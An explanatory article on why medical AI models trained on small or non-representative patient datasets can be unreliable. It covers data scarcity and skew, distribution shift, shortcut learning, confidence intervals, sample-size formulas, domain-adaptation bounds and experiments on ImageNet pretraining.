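# Reliability of medical AI trained on small or non-representative datasets

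## How medical AI is trained when patient data are scarce

A medical AI model is a computer program that uses patterns in earlier patients' data to estimate something about a patient, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung or whether a person in intensive care is likely to die. Developers collect examples with known answers, called labels, rather than writing the patterns down as rules. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Most models that analyze images are deep neural networks with millions of parameters. Models that use clinical records (diagnosis codes, blood tests and vital signs) are often simpler.

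Networks of that size need many examples. With too few they overfit, meaning they memorise the peculiarities of their training patients and then do badly on new ones. Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence*, put the requirement at tens of thousands of labelled samples in one passage and at more than a million in another, so such figures are rough. They also point out that whether a dataset is small depends on the model. A few hundred patients may be enough for a formula with five variables but far too few for a deep network. A small dataset is therefore one with too few patients, or too few with the condition, to fit or test the model precisely.

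### Why patient data are scarce

Some diseases are so rare that a single hospital may see only a few cases a year. For common diseases, scans usually exist but are unlabelled. Only trained physicians can reliably outline a tumour or grade a tissue slide, and Piffer and colleagues note that this work can take longer than developing the algorithm. Some labels also need an expensive laboratory test, such as a biopsy, to confirm what the image suggests. Datasets are small even in international imaging competitions, whose organisers have more resources than most hospitals. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) found a median of 288 training cases and three annotators per task, with experts involved in the labelling in 47% of tasks.

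Privacy rules and the separation between hospitals also limit the data available for training. Studies across several centres are hard to set up, so hospitals often train and test AI on only their own data. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, told a committee of the US Congress that assembling the data for his research on sudden cardiac death took ten years, and that he ended up doing the work with collaborators in Sweden because that was quicker (Obermeyer, 2025, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*). He blamed vendors of electronic records, who restrict access or charge for it, and uncertainty about how to remove identities from images and notes under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Obermeyer co-founded a health-data company, so he has an interest in easier access. Still, European privacy law applied to the Swedish data, which suggests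 that strict privacy law explains only part of the American delay.

### Why the data are skewed

Patients enter a dataset because they live near a particular hospital and had a particular scan, and often because a doctor ordered a particular test. In the United States, these hospitals are concentrated in a few states. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) summarises the researchers' study, published in the journal JAMA, of deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Of 74 papers that used US patients for diagnostic tasks, 56 had at least one group of patients whose home state the researchers could identify. California supplied patients to 22 of the 56, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14. Thirty-four states supplied none. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the same study found that 71% of the papers with a known location used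 patients from at least one of those three states, and about 60% used patients from those states alone.

That count is now out of date, and it covered only one country. Reinke and colleagues reviewed 458 competition tasks from 2018 to 2023, whose datasets other researchers reuse widely. American data appeared in 70% of the tasks, Chinese data in 16%, South American data in 1.3% and African data in 1.0%. The median task used data from one centre and two devices. MRI appeared 4.4 times as often as its share of American imaging would predict, and ultrasound about a sixth as often.

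Public datasets often reuse each other's cases, so they contain fewer distinct patients than their totals suggest. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 public collections with a total of 47,049 scans. Three quarters of the material came from North America and Europe, and 51% of the cases were reused from other collections. A developer who trains a model on one of these datasets and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on some of the same patients.

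The mix of countries represented also depends on what is counted. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 clinical models, attributes about 32% of them to China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% to the European Union and only 18% to the United States. Of those models, 16% used open data registries, so part of the American dominance in competitions probably reflects which hospitals publish their data. Representation also varies by medical field. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries. For commercial systems that read images of the eye, however, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) traces 48 of 192 datasets to such countries, though developers used these for testing and not for training. Eye cameras cost far less than MRI scanners, which may explain some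 of the gap. For mature models, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) lists no patient groups from low-income countries.

For many products on the market, nobody outside the company can do this sort of count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 691 AI devices by 2023. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the published documents gave study locations for 127 of them and patient demographics for 31.

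Skew also arises inside a single hospital, through decisions about whom to test. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) give the example of skin cancer, where doctors biopsy a mole only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels leaves out most ordinary moles. Selective blood testing skews clinical records in the same way. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients at two US teaching hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency to measure differences in testing. They worried that developers train models on whatever results are available. If doctors test one group less, its illnesses go unrecorded more often, and a model may treat the missing record as a sign of good health.

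### Too few patients, or the wrong ones

A non-representative dataset is one whose patients, equipment or disease rates differ from those where the model will be used. Datasets from a single hospital are often both small and non-representative, but a large dataset can be non-representative too. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) pools 1.1 million skin images, which is large for a medical dataset. Children make up about 3% of the patients, and the collection leans heavily towards light-skinned, middle-aged people in Western countries, an imbalance that adding more images from the same clinics would not correct.

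The reverse case is 200 patients drawn at random from the clinic where the model will be used. This sample is representative, but it is so small that chance strongly affects what the model learns and how well it appears to perform. Adding more patients from the same clinic would fix this. Developers designed most of the remedies described below for small datasets. Whether these remedies also help a model with patients unlike those it trained on has to be tested separately.

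### An ordinary project

Suppose a hospital team wants a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It gathers 300 scans from 300 patients, and its radiologists find the condition in 60. The team then splits the patients at random into 210 for training, 30 for checking progress during training, and 60 held back for the final test. Machine-learning researchers call the group of 30 the "validation set", which can be confusing because in medicine validation means testing a finished model.

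A network trained from scratch on 210 patients would almost certainly overfit. The team therefore downloads a backbone, the part of a network that turns an input into numerical features for a later classifier. Other researchers have already trained it, typically on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs.

In transfer learning, a team starts from a model trained on one dataset and adapts it to another task. The team can freeze the backbone and train only a small classifier on top, or it can fine-tune the model by continuing to train the pretrained parameters on a hospital's own X-rays.

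Training can also start from a foundation model, which is pretrained on a large, broad dataset and meant to be reused for many tasks. Medical foundation models learn from large collections of scans, tissue slides or records, often without labels, so the team needs data from its 210 labelled patients only for the last step of training.

The next step is data augmentation, in which the software adds copies of the training scans that are slightly rotated, shifted, brightened or overlaid with noise, and gives them the original labels. These copies train the network to ignore such variations, but they all come from the same 210 people.

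The team may also train a generative model on the real X-rays and add the synthetic X-rays it produces to the training data. Piffer and colleagues describe one such design, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real scans. Both networks improve as they are trained together.

If the finished network is too large for the hospital's computers, the team can use distillation, which trains a smaller student model to reproduce the outputs or features of the larger teacher model. The student then learns from probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance of pneumothorax, whereas the original labels were only yes or no.

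The team then runs the model on the 60 held-back patients, 12 of whom have a collapsed lung. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and flags those who score above a threshold the team chooses. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If it flags 10 of the 12, sensitivity is 83%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. If it flags 5 of the other 48, leaving 43 unflagged, specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

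Abstracts usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5. Here the two groups of 12 and 48 patients form 576 pairs, so if the model orders 518 of them correctly, the AUC is 0.90.

An AUC of 0.90 does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the condition. If the team halved every score from such a model, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who read the scores as risks would underestimate every patient's risk by half.

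The team has done internal validation, a test on patients held back from the same source as the training data. The random split makes the two groups alike by design. Both groups were referred in the same way and scanned on the same machines, and the same radiologists labelled their images, so the test data are in-distribution. External validation uses patients from a hospital, region or period that supplied no training data. Only four of the 77 studies in the review by Piffer and colleagues explicitly reported it. Data from a different source are out-of-distribution, and a good internal result carries over to them only if the differences between the sources don't affect the model's performance.

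### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The standard classification groups shifts by which part of the joint distribution of *x* and *y* has changed, where *x* is the input, such as a scan or a record, and *y* is the label. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) sets out this classification for clinical records.

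Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of scans or records that reach the model. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model whose developers trained it on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men. An ordinary clinic would give it lower-resolution images of older men, whose prostates differ in size and appearance.

A shift in prevalence is a change in P(*y*), the share of patients who have the disease. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, where the model was developed, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. A model whose risk estimates are accurate for the Duke cases will tend to predict too much cancer at Emory and too little in the iCAD dataset.

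In a concept shift, the relation between input and label, written P(*y*|*x*), changes, so the same input now goes with a different probability of the outcome. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives the example of an intensive-care model moved to a hospital where doctors intervene earlier. Patients with the same readings deteriorate less often there, so the model overestimates their risk.

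Castro and colleagues divide dataset shift more finely, by cause. Inputs can change because the patients or the scanners differ, and the relationship between inputs and labels can change because annotators follow different rules or the disease itself looks different in the new population. This is useful in practice because a hospital can standardise its image processing more easily than it can change which patients it treats.

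Moving a model between hospitals tends to involve several of these kinds of difference at once. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and a higher proportion were Black. Data can change within one hospital too. Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained models to predict in-hospital death from the records of more than 40,000 patients at one Boston hospital. They trained one model for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each on every other year. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. The switch coincided with a drop in performance, even though the researchers had merged the old and new codes into common chapters to reduce its effect.

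### Shortcuts

Shift does the most damage when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The standard example applies to the project above. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists this among the documented cases, along with the use of scanner identity to predict hip fracture. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) cites models meant to detect COVID-19 that relied on text markers and the borders of the image.

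Many shortcuts rely on a site signature, the detectable traces that a hospital, scanner or laboratory leaves in an image. If most of the sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model can get most labels right just by recognising the hospital.

A random split cannot expose this shortcut, because the shortcut is present in both the training and test sets. If 9 of the 12 pneumothorax patients in the team's test set already have a drain, a model that has learned to find drains will rank those nine near the top and have a high AUC. It may still miss the other three, who are untreated and for whom the alarm would have been useful.

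## What statistics predicts for small samples and changed populations

Suppose a model detects 27 of the 30 cancers in a test set. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 30 cancer patients from the same clinic would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. If researchers repeated the test many times on new patients and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

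For a proportion, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With a measured sensitivity *s*, *n* patients who have the disease, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the model that detected 27 of 30 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 74% to 97%, so it may be missing anywhere from about one cancer in 30 to one in four. The pneumothorax model flagged 10 of the 12 patients with a collapsed lung, which gives an interval of 55% to 95%.

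The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. If the model had found 270 cancers out of 300, the interval would be 86% to 93%. With very few cases, the interval itself can be wrong. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked the common methods on 24 imaging tasks. Depending on the task and the measure of performance, a method needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases before its intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals for AI devices, but researchers rarely report them. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers on outlining structures in medical images, all from a leading 2023 conference, and found one that did.

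All these intervals assume that the test patients are a random sample of the population of interest, so an interval computed from one hospital's patients does not account for differences between that hospital and others.

### Cross-validation and the best of many models

A team with 300 patients may not want to set 60 of them aside for testing. Cross-validation lets it use every patient for both training and testing. The team divides the patients into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. It reports the average of the five results.

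Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how much cross-validated accuracy differs from true accuracy. In one experiment, he simulated data on which a simple classifier would be right 75% of the time, then compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. From this and results on real brain scans, he estimated the error at about ±15 percentage points with 30 samples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. Roughly one result in ten falls outside these ranges. The median study in his survey of 642 brain-imaging papers had 89 samples.

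Much of this scatter is chance. Even for a fixed model with a true accuracy of 75%, measured accuracy would vary by about ±7 points from one group of 100 patients to the next. Cross-validation adds to this variation because the model changes with the patients it trains on, and repeated scans of the same people add more. Many researchers estimate the uncertainty from the spread between the five cross-validation results, but these results are not independent because any two of the five models share most of their training patients. In Varoquaux's simulations, this method gave error ranges at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

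Random scatter in test scores becomes an upward bias when a team tries many models and reports only the best score. If fifty models are each right 75% of the time and each is tested on a different group of 100 patients, the best score will typically be about 84%, even though all the models are equally accurate. The bias is smaller but still present when the models are tested on the same patients, because they tend to make similar mistakes.

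Varoquaux showed that choosing the best of many analyses can inflate accuracy on small samples. He used brain scans of a volunteer who had looked at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that no model could truly do better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The best variant scored 52% with all 12 sessions, 57% with six, and 71% with four. A researcher who had only the four sessions and published the best variant would have reported an effect that did not exist. Such selection also inflates results across the published literature. Keeping a test set unused until the model is final prevents it, but on a small dataset that test set will also be small. Varoquaux still considers cross-validation the best tool available, because the alternatives rely on stronger assumptions about the data.

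### How many patients a regression needs

For regression models, statisticians can estimate in advance how large the training set must be. Logistic regression, the usual method for clinical records, multiplies each predictor (age, blood pressure and so on) by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk. A model fitted to too few patients overfits, and its predictions for new patients are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. Multiplying all the coefficients by a shrinkage factor *S* below 1 pulls the predictions back towards the average. A model that needs an *S* of 0.9 has overfitted only slightly.

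The biostatistician Richard Riley and his colleagues turned this into a minimum sample size, which Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, write as

*n* = *p* / ((*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)).

Here *p* is the number of coefficients the team will consider, and *R*² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much better the team expects the model to fit than one that gives every patient the average risk. With 20 coefficients, a target *S* of 0.9 and an *R*² of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,700 patients.

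This requirement follows from a standard estimate of *S*, 1 − *p*/*LR*, where *p* is the number of coefficients and *LR*, the likelihood ratio statistic, is the model's total improvement in fit on its training data. For *S* to reach 0.9 with 20 coefficients, *LR* must be 200. At an *R*² of 0.1, each patient adds about 0.118 to *LR*, so reaching 200 takes about 1,700 patients. Doubling the number of coefficients doubles the number of patients required. Better predictors reduce it, to about 800 at an *R*² of 0.2.

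Riley's full method adds two more criteria and requires the largest of the three resulting sample sizes. In an example from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, these were 378, 488 and 232 patients, so the minimum was 488.

The formula is only approximate even for regression. Pate and colleagues simulated about 12,000 scenarios, using datasets of the size the formula gave for a target shrinkage of 0.9. The average shrinkage was between 0.81 and 0.99 in 95% of scenarios. The formula gave too few patients for models with an AUC above about 0.7, the ones hospitals would most want to use, and more than enough for weaker models. A simulation-based version kept average shrinkage between 0.88 and 0.92, although individual datasets still varied widely around these averages.

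### Why the formula does not carry over to deep networks

With ten million parameters instead of 20, the formula gives a required sample of about 850 million patients. Yet networks of that size do learn useful things from a few thousand. The formula assumes that training fits every coefficient freely to the data, but developers constrain networks by starting from pretrained values, penalising large parameters and stopping training early. With these constraints, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many patients a network needs. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from transfer learning: freezing the backbone leaves perhaps a thousand or two parameters to fit to the hospital's own patients, instead of millions.

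But networks also have this problem, and the formula's minimum sample size can be far too low for flexible models. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test models that predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The formula gave a minimum of 456 patients, so the researchers trained several kinds of model on 1,000 different samples of that size and tested each on 100,000 simulated women. The calibration slope in the table is the shrinkage a model still needs. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too close to the average.

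| Model trained on 456 patients | Average calibration slope | Average AUC (best possible 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees and can fit complicated patterns. The comparison favours regression, because the researchers generated the outcomes from a regression formula, and trees as deep as these would overfit most small datasets. Still, an older study, *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014), found a similar result. It simulated outcomes for three groups of patients with cancer or head injuries, generating them from each of several types of model in turn. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC with roughly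 20 to 50 events (patients with the outcome) per predictor. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (another flexible method) could need more than ten times as many.

Riley and colleagues propose replacing the formula with simulation, which works for any type of model. A team developing a model simulates a plausible population, trains the model on many samples from it, and increases the sample size until the results are good enough. The required size depends on what the team wants to guarantee. For one constrained form of regression, 456 patients gave a 70% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, while a 90% chance required about 1,000. Estimating risks reliably for each ethnic group could require even more. The method needs a realistic description of how the predictors vary together. This is much harder to provide for the pixels of an X-ray than for nine clinical measurements,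 so the sample size for image networks must still largely be found by experiment.

### When the disease rate changes

The calculations so far concern new patients from the same population. The simplest change of population is a shift in prevalence. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic where 30% have the disease, it flags 270 of the 300 sick patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 79% of the time.

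If the same model is used to screen 1,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease, it flags 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 16% of the people it flags have the disease, even though its sensitivity, specificity and AUC are unchanged. Negative results become more reliable, because only 0.2% of unflagged people have the disease, compared with 4.5% in the clinic.

If nothing else has changed, the team can correct the risks without new scans by converting each risk into odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new population's disease odds to the old one's. A 50% risk from the clinic's model becomes about 4.5% in the screening programme. Hospitals do this sort of recalibration, usually with some local data. The correction assumes that sick patients look alike in both places, but screening often finds disease at an earlier and less visible stage, which also lowers sensitivity.

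### A limit on the error at a new hospital

For more general changes, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the population that supplied the training data the source and the population where the model will work the target. Their bound, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

target error ≤ source error + ½ distance + λ.

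The source error is the share of the source hospital's patients whom the model gets wrong. The distance is based on how often two models of the type the team is using disagree with each other at each hospital. Half the distance is the largest difference between the two hospitals' disagreement rates that any pair of these models can produce. The last term, λ (lambda), is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this type could achieve.

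The proof compares the team's model with that best joint model. At the source hospital, the rate at which the two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates there. At the target hospital, their disagreement rate can be higher by at most half the distance. Adding the joint model's error rate at the target hospital gives the bound.

A team can estimate the distance without labels from the new hospital by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' scans apart. If the classifier is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, half the distance is about 0.10. With a source error of 5% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most about 19%. If site signatures in the scans reduce the classifier's error to 5%, half the distance is about 0.90 and the bound rises to 99%, which excludes almost no possible error rate.

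More patients from the source hospital reduce the sampling error and bring the source error down to the lowest this type of model can reach. They don't reduce the other two terms, which depend on how the hospitals differ. Suppose the scans at two hospitals are alike but their radiologists would label 10% of them differently. Any model must then be wrong about each of those scans at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%, however many scans the team collects. Adding patients from other hospitals, however, changes the source population and may bring it closer to the target.

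Some developers try to reduce the difference between hospitals by training a network to produce features with the same distribution at each one. This can backfire when disease rates differ. If 30% of patients are sick at one hospital and 2% at another, a model using such features will flag the same share of patients at both. Whatever that share is, the model's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 28%.

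Labelled patients from the target hospital help more reliably. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture, with a weight α on the target patients and 1 − α on the source patients. Raising α reduces the penalty for the difference between the hospitals, which is proportional to 1 − α, but increases sampling error because more weight rests on a few local patients. The best α therefore depends on how different the hospitals are and how many patients each one supplies.

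### Reweighting the patients already in the dataset

Another approach is to give more weight to patients who are rare in the training data but common in the target population. Suppose a dataset has 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and the model will serve equal numbers of both. Each patient's weight should be their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training data, which is 0.53 for group A and 10 for group B. With these weights, the training data matches the target population's mix of groups on average.

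This weighting makes the result noisier, because half of it depends on 50 people. Statisticians measure the effect with the effective sample size, a formula from survey research that *FOSSIL* (2025), a method for training on small and unbalanced datasets, also uses. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 5,263, or 190, so the 1,000 patients carry about as much information as 190 drawn from a balanced population. Doubling group A to 1,900 patients would raise the effective sample size only to 195, whereas adding 50 patients to group B would raise it to 362.

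Giving the two groups exactly equal weight may therefore be the wrong goal. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives the best weights for a simple regression in which the groups differ only in their average outcome. If that difference is as large as the random variation between patients, and the model has ten features, the formula gives group B a total weight of about 42% rather than 50%. With 100 features, the weight falls to about 19%, because a larger model is more sensitive to the peculiarities of the 50 people in group B.

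A deep network that already fits all its training patients perfectly has no errors left to reweight, so weighting the patients makes a noticeable difference only if the developers also constrain the network. Holstege and colleagues used weights only when training the last layer, and their compromise weights generally improved accuracy on standard image and text datasets, including for the worst-served group.

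Weighting cannot help a group that is absent from the training data, because its share is zero and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Copying the 50 patients in group B, with or without small alterations, does not overcome the limit either, because it is another way of giving them more weight. Information about missing patients has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from a backbone trained on other people or from an assumption that the disease looks the same in everyone.

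### Loose bounds and mild shifts

A hospital would find it hard to use such theory as a safety guarantee. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 published bounds on the error in a new population and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Most of the bounds contain a term like λ, which a team cannot estimate without labels from the new population, or a distance that is impractical to calculate for neural networks.

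They then computed four of the more promising bounds on two tasks. One task was to classify whether a chest X-ray was free of findings, using images from two large American collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. In their basic form, all four bounds exceeded 100% error, so they guaranteed nothing. Some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the network and measured only how far further training moved it from there. But the training set had about 246,000 images, including a fifth of the target collection, and the researchers assumed they knew the correct weights exactly. A hospital with 300 scans that wants to know how its model will do somewhere completely new has none of these advantages.

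A model can perform well even when the bound on its error is too loose to be useful. These results describe the worst case over all models of a given type, and the model a team has trained may be far from that worst case. Suppose a classifier can identify the hospital from every X-ray. A pneumothorax model that ignores the traces identifying the hospital might work equally well at both sites, while one that relies on them may fail badly, even though the distance between the two hospitals' data is the same in both cases.

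The distance between two hospitals' data depends on which features a model can use, and so does λ. A backbone that responds to anatomy and discards differences between scanners would reduce that distance without any new patients, but one that preserves those differences would not. Theory cannot predict which kind a given round of pretraining will produce.

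## Experiments on transfer learning from everyday photographs

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) still describes ImageNet as the usual starting point for small medical datasets. Researchers have had to test whether a network pretrained on its photographs is unaffected by differences between hospitals or relies on them. Most of their experiments measure only how much pretraining improves accuracy on patients from the same source as the training data. A few also test the models at other hospitals or on images with deliberately added shortcuts.

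### From photographs to X-rays

During pretraining, the network learns to sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 categories, such as animals and vehicles. Its last layer turns the features from the layers below into 1,000 scores, one for each category. A team that wants to detect pneumothorax removes this layer and adds a new one that produces a single score. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 24 million parameters, the new layer has only about 2,000 of these, which start at random values.

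Training then often has two stages. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, froze everything except the new layer for 50 passes through the training data. They then unfroze the whole network for 10 more passes, with adjustments a tenth as large. Freezing protects the backbone. The new layer starts with random parameters, so it makes large errors at first, and correcting them throughout the network could overwrite useful features. Some teams unfreeze only the last few layers.

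ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Each of its filters is a small grid of numbers that slides across the image, multiplies the pixels beneath it by those numbers and adds up the results. A filter with positive numbers on the left and negative ones on the right responds strongly at vertical edges, where brightness changes from left to right. Juodelyte (2024) explains in *From Cats to CTs* that later layers combine edges into textures, and textures into parts of objects.

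The early filters are the most likely to be useful for scans. The edge of a collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as a thin line, and a filter that responds to the outline of a car may respond to that line too. A feature that detects wheels has no obvious use for scans. Photographs also tend to show one large object, whereas signs of disease can be tiny, like the red dots on the retina that indicate diabetic eye disease.

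### A small gain on large datasets

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) began the debate about how much pretraining on photographs helps. The researchers trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease on more than 200,000 retinal images, starting either from random parameters or from parameters pretrained on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.964 from scratch and 0.967 with pretraining. A simpler network about a third of its size scored 0.962 either way. On chest X-rays, pretraining gave slightly better results for some conditions and slightly worse results for others.

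With only 5,000 retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946. The smaller network's AUC rose from 0.936 to 0.939, so it did better than ResNet-50 when both were trained from scratch. Raghu and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from using a network too large for the data. That is consistent with these results, although the pretrained ResNet-50 still had the highest AUC. Fine-tuning it also worked better than keeping its backbone frozen, even with so few images.

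They then tested how much of the gain came from the learned features. For each layer of ResNet-50, they calculated the mean and variance of the pretrained parameters and drew new random numbers with the same mean and variance. This destroys every edge filter and texture detector but preserves the scale of the parameters, which affects how strongly signals pass from layer to layer and how quickly the network trains. With 10,000 images, the AUC was 0.933 from an ordinary random start, 0.944 with the rescaled random numbers and 0.948 with the pretrained parameters. The rescaled random numbers therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement without any features learned from photographs.

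The features the network did reuse were mostly in its lowest layers. Pretraining only the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed, and the researchers could match that gain with edge filters written by hand from a mathematical formula. But with 5,000 images, pretraining only that layer raised the AUC from 0.922 to 0.929, less than a third of the gain from pretraining the whole network.

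The smallest training set in these experiments had 5,000 images, so the results are of little use to a team with 300 scans. All the test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the results do not show how well the models would work on images from other collections.

### Smaller datasets and transformers

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on five datasets, the smallest with 3,662 retinal photographs, and included transformers, a newer type of network. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Transformers have to learn most of this from data, so they should benefit more from pretraining.

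The table gives their results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. The measure differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Network and dataset | Random start | ImageNet scaling only | ImageNet parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3,662 retinal photographs (agreement with graders) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| ResNet-50, 25,331 skin images (sensitivity) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
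| ResNet-50, 224,316 chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| DeiT-S, 3,662 retinal photographs (agreement with graders) | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| DeiT-S, 25,331 skin images (sensitivity) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| DeiT-S, 224,316 chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |

Pretraining made almost no difference for ResNet-50 on the large chest X-ray collection, as Raghu and colleagues had found. It helped considerably on the two smaller datasets, where scaling alone gave almost none of the benefit. The transformer needed the pretrained features on every dataset, even the largest.

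The two groups still disagree about retinal images. Scaling explained most of ResNet-50's gain in the 2019 experiment with 10,000 images, but almost none of it in the 2022 experiment with 3,662. The experiments used different images and performance measures, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. For a hospital choosing a model, the disagreement matters less than the overall gain, which both groups found to be larger when data were scarce. *Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images* (2023) found that transformers pretrained on ImageNet classify medical images about as well as convolutional networks.

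### More photographs, and tests elsewhere

Another reply to the 2019 results was that ImageNet was too small. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, all at Google, used networks with up to 380 million parameters, pretrained on as many as 300 million photographs. They tested these networks on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The largest model beat a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet by 1.2 points of AUC on both the mammograms and the X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on the skin photographs.

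The models were also tested on patients from elsewhere without further training. Models trained on British mammograms were tested on American ones, models trained on X-rays from Stanford on X-rays from another American hospital, and the skin models on images from cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The gains there were slightly larger, at 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points respectively. Models that performed almost equally well on data from their original source could differ a lot on data from elsewhere. The best and worst chest X-ray models were about one point apart on the Stanford test set and more than four points apart at the other hospital.

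Most of the 6.3-point improvement on the Australian and New Zealand skin images came from the larger, redesigned network, and only 0.9 points came from adding more photographs to its pretraining. For the chest X-rays, the extra photographs contributed 1.3 of the 1.9 points. A public set of 14 million photographs worked nearly as well as Google's private 300 million, so a hospital could get much of the benefit without access to Google's data. Calibration improved on the skin images and otherwise showed no clear trend.

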